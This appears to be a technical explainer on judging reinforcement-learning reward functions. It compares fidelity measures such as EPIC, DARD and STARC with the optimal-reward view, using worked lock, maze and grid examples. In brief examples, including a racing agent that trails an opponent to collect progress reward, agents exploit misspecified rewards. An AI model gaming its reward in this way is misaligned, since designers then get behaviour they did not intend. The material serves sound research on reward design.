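# Two standards for a correct reward function: closeness to the designer's objective and the quality of the policy it trains

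## What a reward function does and two ways to judge it

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error. After each action, the program's surroundings change and it receives a number called the reward. Over many rounds, a training procedure changes the program so that it more often takes actions that led to higher total reward. Researchers have used this method to train programs that play Go and video games, to control robots, and to fit chatbots to the preferences of people who rate their answers. In every case, a person or team, called the designer, has to supply the reward function, which is the rule that turns events into rewards.

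A designer uses a reward function to train a program to do something, such as win a game, open a door or give a helpful answer. The research literature contains two standards for a correct reward function. One is that the reward matches what the designer wants, and the other is that it trains a program to do what the designer wants. A reward that meets one standard often meets the other, but not always. A reward that matches the goal exactly can leave the program with nothing to learn from, and a program can learn to reach the goal from a reward for things the designer does not care about.

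### States, actions, rewards and values

Most of the theory models the situation as a Markov decision process, a chain of steps with a decision at each one. The state s is everything about the present that affects what happens next. In chess, it is roughly the position on the board and whose turn it is. An action a is one of the choices available in that state. After the action, the process moves to a new state s′, by a fixed rule or by chance, and the learner receives a reward R(s, a, s′), which is a single number. Many tasks come in episodes, which begin at a starting state and stop at a terminal state, after which there are no further actions or rewards. A policy π is the rule the trained system uses to choose actions. If the rule involves chance, π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s.

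The return of an episode adds up its rewards and usually counts the later ones for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99 a reward of 1 that arrives a hundred steps from now counts for about 0.37; at γ = 1 it counts in full. The value of a state under a policy is the average return from that state onward if the system follows the policy:

V^π(s) = E[G | start in s, follow π]

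A best policy is one with the highest value from the start, and a task may have several.

The designer's objective is a score on outcomes that expresses what the designer wants. J(π) is the average score of policy π on that objective, whatever reward trained π. The regret of π relative to a better policy π* is J(π*) − J(π), the average score lost by using π instead of π*.

The learner is the training algorithm together with its model, its starting point and its way of exploring, and the training budget is the amount of experience or computation that it gets. Q-learning, a classic algorithm, shows where the reward enters. It keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for each state and action, an estimate of the return that follows if the system takes a in s and acts as well as possible afterwards. After every step it revises one entry:

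Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α (r + γ max Q(s′, a′))

The maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in the next state, and the learning rate α sets how far a single observation moves the estimate. The program usually takes the action with the highest table entry and sometimes a random one, to explore. Grześ (2017) notes in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that the table converges to the correct values from any starting numbers if α shrinks in the right way. This guarantee puts no limit on how long convergence takes, but every real learner has limited training time.

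### One function with two jobs

Usually, the same reward function appears in both the update above and the final score. *The Optimal Reward Problem*, J. Sorg's 2011 University of Michigan dissertation, points out that these are two different jobs: evaluating the agent (the program that acts) and guiding its behaviour during learning. Sorg therefore used two functions. The designer's reward scores the histories that the agent produces, and the agent's reward feeds the learning algorithm. The designer can then choose the agent's reward freely, as one more setting of the design.

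His example is a program meant to win at chess as often as possible. A reward for winning and a penalty for losing match that goal, but they come only once per game, so the algorithm has to work out which of many moves led to the result. A bonus for capturing the opposing queen comes sooner and more often. But capturing queens isn't the designer's goal, and a program trained with this bonus could end up pursuing them even when that loses games.

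Some well-known projects reward only the final outcome, while others also reward intermediate progress. Mathewson (2024) collects several examples in *The Reward Problem*. The Go program of Silver and colleagues (2016) received +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other step, which was enough when combined with deep neural networks and search. OpenAI's team for the video game Dota 2 (2019) instead trained on a weighted sum of signals from the game. When the team rewarded only wins and losses in a comparison run, training was about ten times slower and plateaued for a while partway through. Sony's racing program for Gran Turismo (2022) earned reward for progress around the track. Against a fast opponent, it learned to follow behind and collect that reward without risking a collision, so the team added a reward for overtaking. Sony's designers adjusted the reward in response to the agent's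 behaviour, while their objective, a program that wins races within the bounds of sportsmanship, stayed the same.

Mathewson also quotes the standard textbook by Sutton and Barto, in which success depends on how well the reward frames the designer's goal and assesses progress towards it. A single function may do both, as in Go, but the mathematics doesn't require this, since the Q-learning update accepts any numbers. Sorg notes that a designer can care about features of the environment that the agent cannot observe, so evaluation may use facts that never reach the agent. He adds that two reward functions that encode the same preferences can lead the same agent to behave differently.

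Sorg sets aside the separate problem that designers often do not fully know their own preferences. A designer who rewards a self-driving car for arriving and punishes it for crashing may find that it drives on the shoulder, because she left her preference against that out of the reward. With the queen bonus, the designer knows exactly what she wants and still has a reason to train on something else.

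### A lock with n presses

Suppose a lock opens after n correct presses in a row. At each step, one of two buttons is correct. A wrong press ends the episode, and the next attempt starts from the beginning. The designer only wants the lock to open, so her objective gives 1 to an episode that opens it and 0 to any other. The obvious reward function matches this objective by giving 1 for the press that opens the lock and 0 for every other press, with γ = 1. Researchers call a reward given only when the whole task is done a success-only or sparse reward.

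The state is k, the number of correct presses so far. The best policy presses the correct button at every k and has value 1. A policy that presses at random has value 2⁻ⁿ from the start, where n is the number of presses required. That is 1/8 for three presses and 1/1,048,576 for twenty, so at twenty presses its regret is almost 1.

When Q-learning starts on the twenty-press lock, its table is full of zeros. A failed episode gives only zero rewards, so the update replaces each 0 by (1 − α)·0 + α·(0 + 0), which is 0 again. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) says that, in general, an agent without any reward signal cannot update its parameters and keeps acting at random until it gets a nonzero reward. Here that takes about a million episodes on average. This description fits some learners less well. For example, if the entries started high, each failure would lower one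 of them, and the program would move on to the other button.

### Potential-based shaping

A common remedy is to add rewards along the way, a practice known as reward shaping. Arbitrary additions can change the task. Grześ recounts that early experimenters found their programs settling on the wrong behaviour, one reason being that a bonus in some region made it profitable to leave and come back many times. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of addition that leaves the best policies unchanged. The designer picks any function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state, and adds to the ordinary reward for each step

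F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Moving to a state of higher potential earns a bonus and moving back incurs an equal penalty, apart from discounting, so a round trip yields no net gain. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that without further assumptions about the process, any change to the reward other than a potential-based one or a positive linear transformation may make the learner's best policy a poor one for the original task.

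The proof that an addition of this form is harmless is a short sum. Take an episode that passes through states s₀, s₁, …, s_N and stops at s_N, and let U be its return under the original reward. The shaped return is

U_Φ = Σ γⁱ [Rᵢ + γΦ(sᵢ₊₁) − Φ(sᵢ)], summed from i = 0 to N − 1

Every state strictly between the first and the last contributes its potential twice, once as +γⁱΦ(sᵢ) when the episode enters it and once as −γⁱΦ(sᵢ) when the episode leaves it. These terms cancel in pairs, like the sections of a folding telescope, and what remains is

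U_Φ = U + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The term Φ(s₀) is the same for every policy, so it cannot affect which policy is best. The term γᴺΦ(s_N) depends on where the episode ends, which the policy influences. Grześ gives an example in which this changes the best policy. From a state of potential 0, the agent chooses between two terminal states, one with reward 0 and potential 1000, the other with reward 100 and potential 10. With shaping, entering the first gives 1000γ and entering the second gives 100 + 10γ, so the first becomes the better choice when γ exceeds 10/99. His fix is to set the potential to zero at whatever state an episode ends in. Then U_Φ = U − Φ(s₀), and the ranking of policies stays the same.

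For the lock, let the potential Φ be k/n after k correct presses and 0 once the episode ends, either with a wrong press or with the lock opening. Each correct press before the last raises the potential by 1/n, so its reward is 1/n. The reward for the last correct press is the original 1 minus the accumulated potential (n − 1)/n, which is also 1/n. A wrong press after k correct ones gives a reward of −k/n. The rewards for a four-press lock are as follows.

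| Correct presses so far | Potential | Next press correct | Next press wrong | Total of an attempt that fails here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/4 | +1/4 | −1/4 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/2 | +1/4 | −1/2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3/4 | +1/4 (1 − 3/4) | −3/4 | 0 |

An attempt that opens the lock receives a total reward of 1 and a failed attempt receives 0, as under the success-only reward. Only the timing of the rewards differs. A Q-learning table that starts at zero now changes at the first correct press, when the entry for the correct button at k = 0 rises to α/n.

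Setting the potential to zero at the end of an attempt matters on the lock too. Suppose the potential instead stayed at k/n after a failure and at 1 after success. On a four-press lock, an attempt that fails after three correct presses would total 3/4, and an attempt that opens the lock would total 2. Opening the lock would still be best. But a policy that always gets three presses right and misses the fourth would average 0.75, while a policy that opens the lock three times in ten and otherwise fails at the first press would average 0.6. The designer's objective gives the first policy 0 and the second 0.3.

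### The two standards

Under the fidelity standard, a reward function is correct to the extent that it ranks policies as the designer's objective does. A researcher can check this without training anything, for instance with a reward distance, which measures how far apart two reward functions are. Under the trained-policy standard, a reward function is correct to the extent that the policy a given learner gets from it scores well on the designer's objective, so checking it requires training a policy first. Searching for the reward function whose trained policy scores highest is called the optimal reward problem.

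Recent papers state their problems in both ways. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) a true reward function expresses the designer's preferences over outcomes. The agent does not have access to it and optimises a proxy reward, which the paper treats as an approximation of the true one. A typical proxy is a neural network that researchers fit to people's choices between pairs of outputs. On this picture the natural complaint about a proxy is that it departs from the original. *RDA* (2026) takes the other route and, building on work by Singh and colleagues from 2009, defines reward design as finding

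R* ∈ arg max S(L(E, R), I)

where L is the learning algorithm, E the environment, I the designer's instruction and S a score for how well the trained policy's behaviour fits the instruction. The reward appears only as an input to L, and the definition does not require it to resemble I.

The fidelity standard assumes that the objective and the reward can be put in the same form. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) showed when that holds. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. If the preferences satisfy four classical axioms of rational preference (completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity), each history can be given a numerical utility, and the reward for a step can always be defined as the utility it adds. That reward may depend on the entire past. For the reward to depend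 only on the latest step, the preferences must also satisfy a fifth axiom, which says that putting the same step before two different histories may shrink the strength of preference between them by a discount factor attached to that step, but may not change it in any other way. The five axioms together are both necessary and sufficient for such a reward to exist. Bowling and colleagues extend this result to the case where a designer holds the preferences and a separate agent does the learning. The theorem does not cover how likely a learner is to succeed when trained on that reward.

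On the lock, the success-only reward meets the fidelity standard perfectly at every length, since it is the designer's objective. The shaped reward does too, because every policy earns the same average return from both. Applying the trained-policy standard requires specifying the length, the learner and the budget. With three presses, random pressing opens the lock once in eight attempts on average, so Q-learning from a table of zeros soon receives a reward it can learn from. With twenty presses and a budget of 10,000 episodes, the chance that the same learner ever receives a reward from the success-only function is slightly under 1%.

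## Judging a reward by its distance from the designer's objective

For the lock, a few lines of algebra showed, without any training, that the success-only reward and the shaped reward rank all policies alike. Many reward functions are harder to check because they are neural networks fitted to human data, such as demonstrations of a task or choices between two behaviours. Researchers have usually tested such a learned reward by training a policy on it and scoring the policy. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) argued that this test can reject a correct reward or accept a wrong one. They proposed directly measuring the distance between the learned reward and the true one.

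### What a training test can get wrong

Gleave and colleagues call the usual test the rollout method, where a rollout is a recorded run of a policy. The method gives a false negative when the reward matches what people want but the training algorithm fails to optimise it. On the twenty-press lock, a researcher who looked only at the policy Q-learning produced would reject a reward identical to the objective.

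Judging a reward by the policy it trains gives a false positive when a wrong reward happens to produce the right behaviour. Suppose the user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the agent learns a reward that ranks A first, C second and B last. As long as the agent can reach A, it goes there and its behaviour looks correct. If A becomes unreachable after deployment, the agent goes to C, the state the user likes least.

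*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) describes a learned reward of this kind. In a small grid, the goal block appeared in either the top left or the bottom right corner, and the true reward was 1 for covering the block and 0 otherwise. The researchers trained a neural network on an expert's moves, labelled with the true reward. The network learned a different rule, roughly "0 if a goal block is visible after the move, 1 if none is". The two rules agree on the original grid because the agent hides the block by standing on it. The researchers then tested the network on transitions they had made by hand. It gave a value close to 1 when there was no goal, and close to 0 when there were two goals and the agent had just reached one of them.

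They then trained policies on both rewards in the original grid and in a new one that had goals in both corners. In each grid, the policies trained on the two rewards had almost identical returns, even though the learned reward's outputs in the new grid were badly wrong. Michaud and colleagues describe an environment where the learned reward would fail, in which an object deletes every goal block when the agent touches it. They did not build this environment, so the failure is a prediction. In the two grids they did build, the training test was right about the policies.

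Testing a reward by training a policy on it is also slow, and Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) add in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* that an experimental policy often cannot be allowed to act in driving or medicine. Michaud and colleagues argue that a reward may be easier to inspect than the policy trained on it. In an example they borrow from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a passenger in a strange city cannot predict the driver's next turn but knows that the car will end up at the airport. The advantage of checking the reward should grow if policies become more complicated as systems become more capable, while human objectives stay about as complicated as they are now.

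Sutton and Barto (2018) give similar advice on writing rewards by hand in their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, telling designers that the reward should convey "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* they apply this to chess, where they would reward only winning, and not taking pieces or controlling the centre, for the same reason that Sorg's queen bonus was risky. The rule still allows frequent rewards. For a robot escaping from a maze, Sutton and Barto mention a reward of −1 for every step before it gets out, which expresses a wish for a quick escape. Potential-based shaping fits the rule poorly, since a designer uses it to pass on knowledge about how to do the task, but it avoids the queen bonus's risk because it leaves the best policies unchanged.

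### How EPIC works

The size of the difference between two reward functions does not measure how differently they rank policies. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons. Multiplying a reward function by a positive number does not change how it ranks policies, but a large enough number makes the result differ from the original by an arbitrarily large amount. And a reward function whose values are all close to zero differs only slightly from its negative, although the two rank policies in opposite orders.

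The distance that Gleave and colleagues proposed is called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. It treats two rewards R_A and R_B as equivalent when, for some positive number λ and some potential Φ,

R_B(s, a, s′) = λR_A(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Equivalent rewards have the same best policies in every environment with the same states, actions and discount, wherever episodes start and whichever states the actions lead to. EPIC should therefore give them a distance of 0.

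It begins by removing the shaping. The canonical form of a reward R is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where S and S′ are states and A is an action, all drawn independently at random. The quantity E[R(s, A, S′)] is the average reward for leaving s towards a random state. If a designer adds a potential to s, every reward for leaving s falls by that amount and so does the average, so subtracting the average cancels the change. The term with s′ does the same for the state the agent enters, and the last term removes any constant shift.

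In an example environment with two rooms, X and Y, and a discount of 0.5, the plain reward gives 1 for going from X to Y and 0 for everything else. The shaped reward adds a shaping term whose potential is 4 in Y and 0 in X.

| Move | Plain reward | Shaped reward | Canonical form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| X to X | 0 | 0 | −0.375 |
| X to Y | 1 | 3 | 0.375 |
| Y to X | 0 | −4 | 0.125 |
| Y to Y | 0 | −2 | −0.125 |

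For the move from X to Y, the plain reward gives 1 + 0.5 × 0 − 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.375. The shaped reward gives 3 + 0.5 × (−3) − 1.5 − 0.5 × (−0.75), which is also 0.375.

EPIC then compares the canonical forms on a sample of transitions. The researcher chooses a coverage distribution, which fixes how often each transition appears in the sample, and computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two sets of canonical rewards. The distance is

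D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 when the canonical rewards are perfectly correlated, about 0.71 when they are uncorrelated and 1 when they are perfectly negatively correlated. Correlation ignores scale, so multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change the distance.

Gleave and colleagues compared four rewards on a three-by-three grid. Sparse and Dense look different, but their EPIC distance is 0 because Dense is a rescaled and shaped version of Sparse. Path and Cliff have a distance of 0.27, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.85. If the agent always moves where it intends, Path and Cliff have the same best policy, so someone who compared only the trained policies could wrongly conclude that the rewards are equivalent. If the agent sometimes slips, the best policy for Cliff follows the top row, which incurs a penalty of 1 but stays away from a drop with a penalty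 of 4.

Gleave and colleagues also tested a simpler method, which correlates the total rewards of whole episodes, on a task where the agent accelerates along a line to reach the middle. Shaping changes an episode's total by an amount that depends on where the episode starts, so with random starts the simpler method gave two equivalent rewards a distance of 0.56, while EPIC gave them a distance below 0.001.

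### The regret bound

EPIC comes with a theorem about what a small distance guarantees. Let π_A be a best policy for reward R_A and π_B a best policy for R_B, and let J_A be the average return under R_A. Then

J_A(π_A) − J_A(π_B) ≤ 16K‖R_A‖₂ D(R_A, R_B) / (1 − γ)

The left side is the regret of following the best policy for the wrong reward. On the right, ‖R_A‖₂ measures the overall size of the rewards, and K measures how well the coverage distribution matches what the two policies do. At every time step, the coverage distribution must give each transition at least 1/K of the probability that either policy gives it. If the coverage distribution leaves out a transition that one of the policies uses, no finite K exists and the theorem does not apply. When the theorem applies, its bound holds even in untested environments, which a training run cannot guarantee.

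The bound is loose, however. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and ‖R_A‖₂ = 1, no policy's regret can exceed 2/(1 − γ), so the theorem adds information only when the distance is below 1/(8K). K is at least 1, and with uniform coverage Gleave and colleagues guarantee only that it is at most the number of states squared times the number of actions. For a nine-cell grid with five actions that limit is 405, and at K = 405 the distance would have to be below about 0.0003. Coverage that leaves out impossible transitions gives a smaller K and a tighter bound. Gleave and colleagues also show that no distance can guarantee a minimum regret in every environment. If the next state is random whatever the agent does, all policies score the same and even a terrible reward causes no regret.

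### The maze experiment

Because the bound is so loose, most of the evidence that EPIC is useful comes from experiments. The main one uses PointMaze, a simulated task in which a point has to get around a wall to reach a goal. Gleave and colleagues learned rewards for it with four methods. One fitted a network to the true reward at each step, and another fitted a network to preferences between short pieces of behaviour. The other two were versions of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which learns a reward from expert demonstrations while it trains a policy, called the generator, to imitate the expert. One version scored only states, and the other scored states and actions. All the data came from a program with access to the true reward, so human error played no part.

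They also wrote a reward called Mirage by hand to make the distances fail. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the goal.

The experiment measured each reward's EPIC distance from the true reward in the original maze, using three kinds of coverage: an agent moving at random, an expert, and a mixture that switches between the two. It then trained new policies on each reward, both in the original maze and in one with the wall in a different place, and scored them on the true reward. Returns are averaged over nine training runs, and returns nearer to zero are better.

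| Reward | Distance, random coverage | Distance, expert coverage | Distance, mixed coverage | Return, original maze | Return, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
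| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | < 0.001 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The distance separated the two learned rewards that trained good policies from the two that did not, whichever coverage the researchers used. This also held for the changed maze, although they computed the distances only in the original one. On the task with the line, a low-precision version of EPIC made 25 comparisons in 17 seconds, while training policies on the same rewards took more than four hours.

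A training test can mislead, as the AIRL rewards show. Their generators scored −5.43 and −5.05 in the original maze, about as well as policies trained on the true reward. A researcher who judged the rewards by these generators would have accepted both. But new policies trained from scratch on the finished rewards scored −27.3 and −30.7, and EPIC also detected the problem. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable on the transitions that the generator made but wrong on those that a new policy makes while it learns.

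The table gives EPIC less support among the rewards that worked. In the changed maze, the reward learned from preferences trained policies that did better on the designer's own score than those trained on the true reward, even though the true reward's distance from itself is zero by definition. The 95% intervals for return do not overlap (−5.22 to −4.88 for the learned reward, −7.14 to −5.82 for the true reward). In this maze the distances identified the useless rewards but did not correctly rank the useful ones.

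### Mirage and the choice of coverage

Under random coverage, Mirage appears closer to the true reward than any of the learned rewards, and under expert coverage it is indistinguishable from the true reward, because the random and expert agents rarely or never go near the spot where Mirage is wrong. The mixed agent gets around the wall and then wanders, so it does visit the spot, and Mirage's distance from the true reward rises to 0.397.

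The same problem appears in the confidence interval that Gleave and colleagues report for Mirage under random coverage, which runs from 0.003 to 0.035 around an estimate of 0.017, an error of 108%. The estimate depends on how many of the sampled transitions happen to fall near the spot. They write that the relative error is below 1% for all the EPIC distances, but this holds for the four learned rewards and not for Mirage.

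Poor coverage can also make a good reward look bad. When Gleave and colleagues confined the random agent to a small square that excluded the goal, the regression reward's distance from the designer's objective rose from 0.036 to 0.705, about the same as the states-only AIRL reward's.

Gleave and colleagues advise choosing a distribution that covers the plausible transitions broadly. They also point out that no black-box test, including the rollout method, can detect errors on transitions it never visits. That is true, but a policy in training visits transitions unevenly. It seeks out high reward, so it tends to find the places where the reward is too high. Training on Mirage exposed the flaw in both mazes, while EPIC missed it with two of the three coverage distributions. The mixed distribution revealed the flaw, but it used an expert that Gleave and colleagues had trained on the true reward,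 so good coverage in this experiment also required training a policy.

### Impossible transitions and DARD

EPIC's canonical form averages over moves between every pair of states, including moves that no action can make. This is deliberate, since a move that is impossible in the training environment may be possible after deployment. But it causes trouble with learned rewards, because a network trained only on a household robot rolling across a room gives arbitrary values for the robot teleporting across it, and EPIC includes those values in its average.

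Wulfe and colleagues built the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) to avoid this problem. It replaces the random next states in the canonical form with states that a model of the environment predicts, so the reward network is mostly evaluated on transitions like those it was trained on. But it assumes that the environment will behave the same way after deployment.

Wulfe and colleagues compared EPIC and DARD on Reacher, a simulated robot arm. With random coverage, EPIC placed the reward learned from preferences at 0.165 from the true reward and the one learned by regression at 0.182. The policies trained on these rewards scored 32.8 and 82.3, so EPIC ranked them in the wrong order. DARD gave 0.064 and 0.050, which is the right order, though the difference is small given how far apart the policies' scores were. When the researchers also trained the regression network on impossible transitions,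 its EPIC distance fell to 0.027, which supports their explanation of the error. They also report that DARD picks up noise in the reward network where neighbouring transitions all have nearly the same reward, as in robotics with very short time steps.

### STARC

Skalse and colleagues wanted a distance with guarantees in both directions, and they first asked when two rewards rank all policies identically. In a fixed environment with finitely many states and actions, this happens exactly when the rewards differ by some combination of potential shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and S′-redistribution. S′-redistribution changes the rewards for an action's possible outcomes while keeping their average the same. For example, if an action leads to one of two outcomes with equal chance, giving a reward of 0 for one and 2 for the other is equivalent to giving 1 for each. S′-redistribution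 also includes any change to the reward for an impossible transition, since that never affects an average. EPIC and DARD remove differences in shaping and scale, but not differences due to S′-redistribution.

Their family of distances, Standardised Reward Comparison or STARC, has three steps. The canonicalisation removes shaping and redistribution together. One way of doing it uses the value function V of any fixed policy, for instance random behaviour, computed under the reward R:

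c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

The average is over the next states S′ that action a can lead to from s. The result is how much better or worse the action is than following the fixed policy from s. The normalisation then divides this function by its size under some norm, which removes differences in scale. The last step is to measure an ordinary distance between the two normalised functions. A program that can run the environment and estimate the value of a fixed policy can approximate all three steps, so researchers don't need to know the transition probabilities in advance.

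A STARC distance is 0 exactly when two rewards put all policies in the same order, which is the fidelity standard written as a number. Skalse and colleagues call a distance d sound if there is a constant U such that, whenever reward R₂ ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁,

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂)

Here J₁ is the average return under R₁, and max J₁ − min J₁ is the range from the worst policy to the best. Suppose R₁ is the designer's objective. A distance is sound if following R₂'s preference between any two policies loses at most a fraction of this range proportional to the distance d. It is complete if, for some positive constant L, there is always a pair of policies on which following R₂ loses at least L · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d. When a distance is both sound and complete, worst-case regret is low exactly when the distance is small.

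All STARC distances are both sound and complete. Skalse and colleagues also proved that any two distances with both properties agree up to constant factors, meaning that each lies between two fixed multiples of the other. They conclude that this is essentially a complete answer to how to measure the difference between rewards. The reason for the result is geometric. A policy can be written as a list of how often it makes each transition, with later transitions discounted, and its return is the sum of each entry times the reward for that transition. A reward function is then a direction in the space of such lists. The angle between two of these directions, after removing the part of each that adds the same return under every policy, determines the worst-case regret, and STARC distances measure that angle up to constant factors.

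EPIC is not sound in any environment. Its regret bound scales with ‖R_A‖₂, the size of the rewards, which can be enormous even when the best and worst policies differ very little in value. Suppose two reward functions both pay a huge bonus for teleporting, which is impossible, and are opposites on everything the robot can do, so they rank every pair of policies in opposite orders. As the bonus grows, it dominates the correlation and the EPIC distance approaches 0. The inequality of Gleave and colleagues still holds because ‖R_A‖₂ grows too, but it becomes too loose to exclude any amount of regret. EPIC is not complete either, since some reward functions rank policies identically in every environment and still have a positive EPIC distance.

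DARD falls between the two. It uses knowledge of the environment, as STARC does, but Wulfe and colleagues did not derive a regret bound for it, and Skalse and colleagues show that it is not complete. Their counterexample is a loop of three states in which every action leads to the next state. In this loop, two rewards that differ only on impossible moves rank the policies identically, but DARD gives them a positive distance because one term of its formula can include those moves.

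Skalse and colleagues generated random environments with 32 states and 4 actions and measured how well each distance correlated with regret across 49,152 pairs of rewards. With the same norm, the correlation was 0.856 for STARC with the value-based canonicalisation, 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD. With a different norm, STARC reached 0.873. The STARC canonicalisation beat EPIC's in 40 of 42 combinations of normalisation and metric.

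In Reacher, which has continuous states, the results were rougher. Skalse and colleagues estimated the distance from the true reward to four others: a shaped copy (0.90), a version with a second, less valuable target (1.26), a random function (1.38) and the negative of the true reward (1.71). The order is right, but the shaped copy is equivalent to the true reward, so its distance should have been 0. They attribute the error to sampling noise, which can only increase the estimate. That may not matter for ranking candidates, but a researcher with a single learned reward and an estimate of 0.9 could not tell from the estimate whether the reward was equivalent to the objective.

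### What the guarantees leave out

On the twenty-press lock, the success-only reward is the same function as the designer's objective, so its distance from that objective is 0 by every one of these measures. By EPIC's theorem, the best policies for the two score equally well. This doesn't help a learner that almost never sees a reward, because the theorem doesn't cover whether a learner can find those policies.

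Soundness, as Skalse and colleagues define it, applies to every pair of policies and not only the best ones, so it also covers training runs that stop early. If a run starts at one policy and ends at another that earns at least as much on the learned reward, the objective cannot have fallen by more than the bound allows. This protects the designer against a reward that leads training astray, as Mirage does. It does not guarantee any improvement, since a run that never learns to open the lock also meets the condition. The correlations with regret don't show whether such a run will improve either, because Skalse and colleagues measured regret between optimal policies.

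A reward that is far from the designer's objective may still train a good policy. Completeness guarantees only that, for some pair of policies, the reward favors the one that does much worse by the designer's objective, and a particular learner may never face that choice. For example, Path and Cliff are 0.27 apart by EPIC but have the same best policy on a grid without slipping.

Because shaping doesn't change these distances, they don't measure its effect on training. Wulfe and colleagues give an example in their other environment, where an agent has to reach a goal while avoiding bouncing balls. Policies trained on the true reward, which is given near the goal, scored 9.61 on average, while those trained on a shaped version of it scored 12.0. The DARD and EPIC distances between the two rewards are both 0, which is correct under the fidelity standard. The reward learned from preferences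 had the largest DARD distance from the true reward, 0.110 with random coverage, but policies trained on it scored 10.8, better than those trained on the true reward.

Finally, measuring a reward's distance from the objective requires a true reward to compare it with, and researchers learn rewards mainly when nobody can write one down. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is rarely possible outside benchmarks and suggest two alternatives. The first is to fit a reference reward to a large set of human data and measure other rewards from that. If the reference is within ε of the objective, a reward's distance from the objective is at most its distance from the reference plus ε, although finding ε requires querying the true reward at least a limited number of times. The second is to learn rewards with several methods or data sets, see which rewards cluster together, and put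 more trust in the larger clusters. This works if the methods make different mistakes, but rewards fitted to the same people's judgements could agree closely and share those people's mistakes.

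## Judging a reward by the policy it trains

Under EPIC or STARC, differing from the designer's objective can only worsen a reward function's score. Animals suggest that a difference can help. Natural selection favours those that leave more descendants, but their reward signals respond to eating, sex, play and exploration, some of which lead to more descendants only years later, if at all. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) uses this observation to define a good reward function, with evolution in the designer's place. A fitness function scores the animal's whole life, and the best reward function is the one whose learner achieves the highest fitness, whatever that reward function looks like.

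### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a longer paper from 2010, state the definition formally. The problem has four parts:

- an agent A, meaning a learning algorithm with all its settings and its way of exploring
- a set 𝓡 of reward functions that A can use
- a probability distribution P over the environments in which A should do well
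- a fitness function F, which gives a number to each history h, the complete record of what A observed and did in its lifetime

The optimal reward function is

r* = arg max E[F(h)], over all r in 𝓡

E averages over environments drawn from P and over the histories that A produces in them while learning from r. As in the definition from *RDA*, r need not resemble F.

F can be any function of histories. The main restriction is that 𝓡 must contain the fitness-based reward, which rewards the agent for fitness as it gains it. Since r* by definition maximizes average fitness over 𝓡, an agent with r* does at least as well on average as the same agent with the fitness-based reward. This holds only for the true maximum, so a designer who guesses at a reward, or who tests candidates on too few simulated lives, can easily pick one that does worse than the fitness-based reward.

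Fitness in this sense is measured over the agent's whole life, so meals the agent misses while learning count against its reward function. The score J(π) of a finished policy does not include them.

Suppose the fitness for the twenty-press lock counts openings in 10,000 episodes, and the set 𝓡 contains only the success-only reward and the shaped reward. The shaped reward is then optimal for Q-learning that starts from a table of zeros. But both rewards rank all policies the same way, so this example gives no reason to prefer a reward that ranks policies differently from the objective. Singh and his co-authors looked for such a reason in simulations.

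### A penalty for thirst

The first world is a six-by-six grid of four rooms, with barriers that the agent has to walk around. Within a life, which lasts 75,000 steps, one corner always has food and another always has water, but the corners change from one life to the next. The agent can move, eat and drink. After a meal it is not hungry for one step, and each such step adds 1 to its fitness. Drinking adds nothing, but a thirsty agent cannot eat, and after a drink thirst returns with probability 0.1 at every step. An agent that needs ten steps to get from the water to the food will arrive before it is thirsty again only about 35% of the time.

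The agent learns by Q-learning. Singh and colleagues allowed reward functions that depend only on whether the agent is hungry and whether it is thirsty, which makes four numbers between −1 and 1, and they tried 3,240 combinations. For each one they also tried a range of learning rates and exploration rates and kept the best result, so a poor setting of the learner is unlikely to explain why a reward failed. The best reward function was this:

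| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry nearly all the time, so the top row matters most. In that row, the agent gets 0.04 less reward per step when it is thirsty, although the fitness function doesn't depend on thirst.

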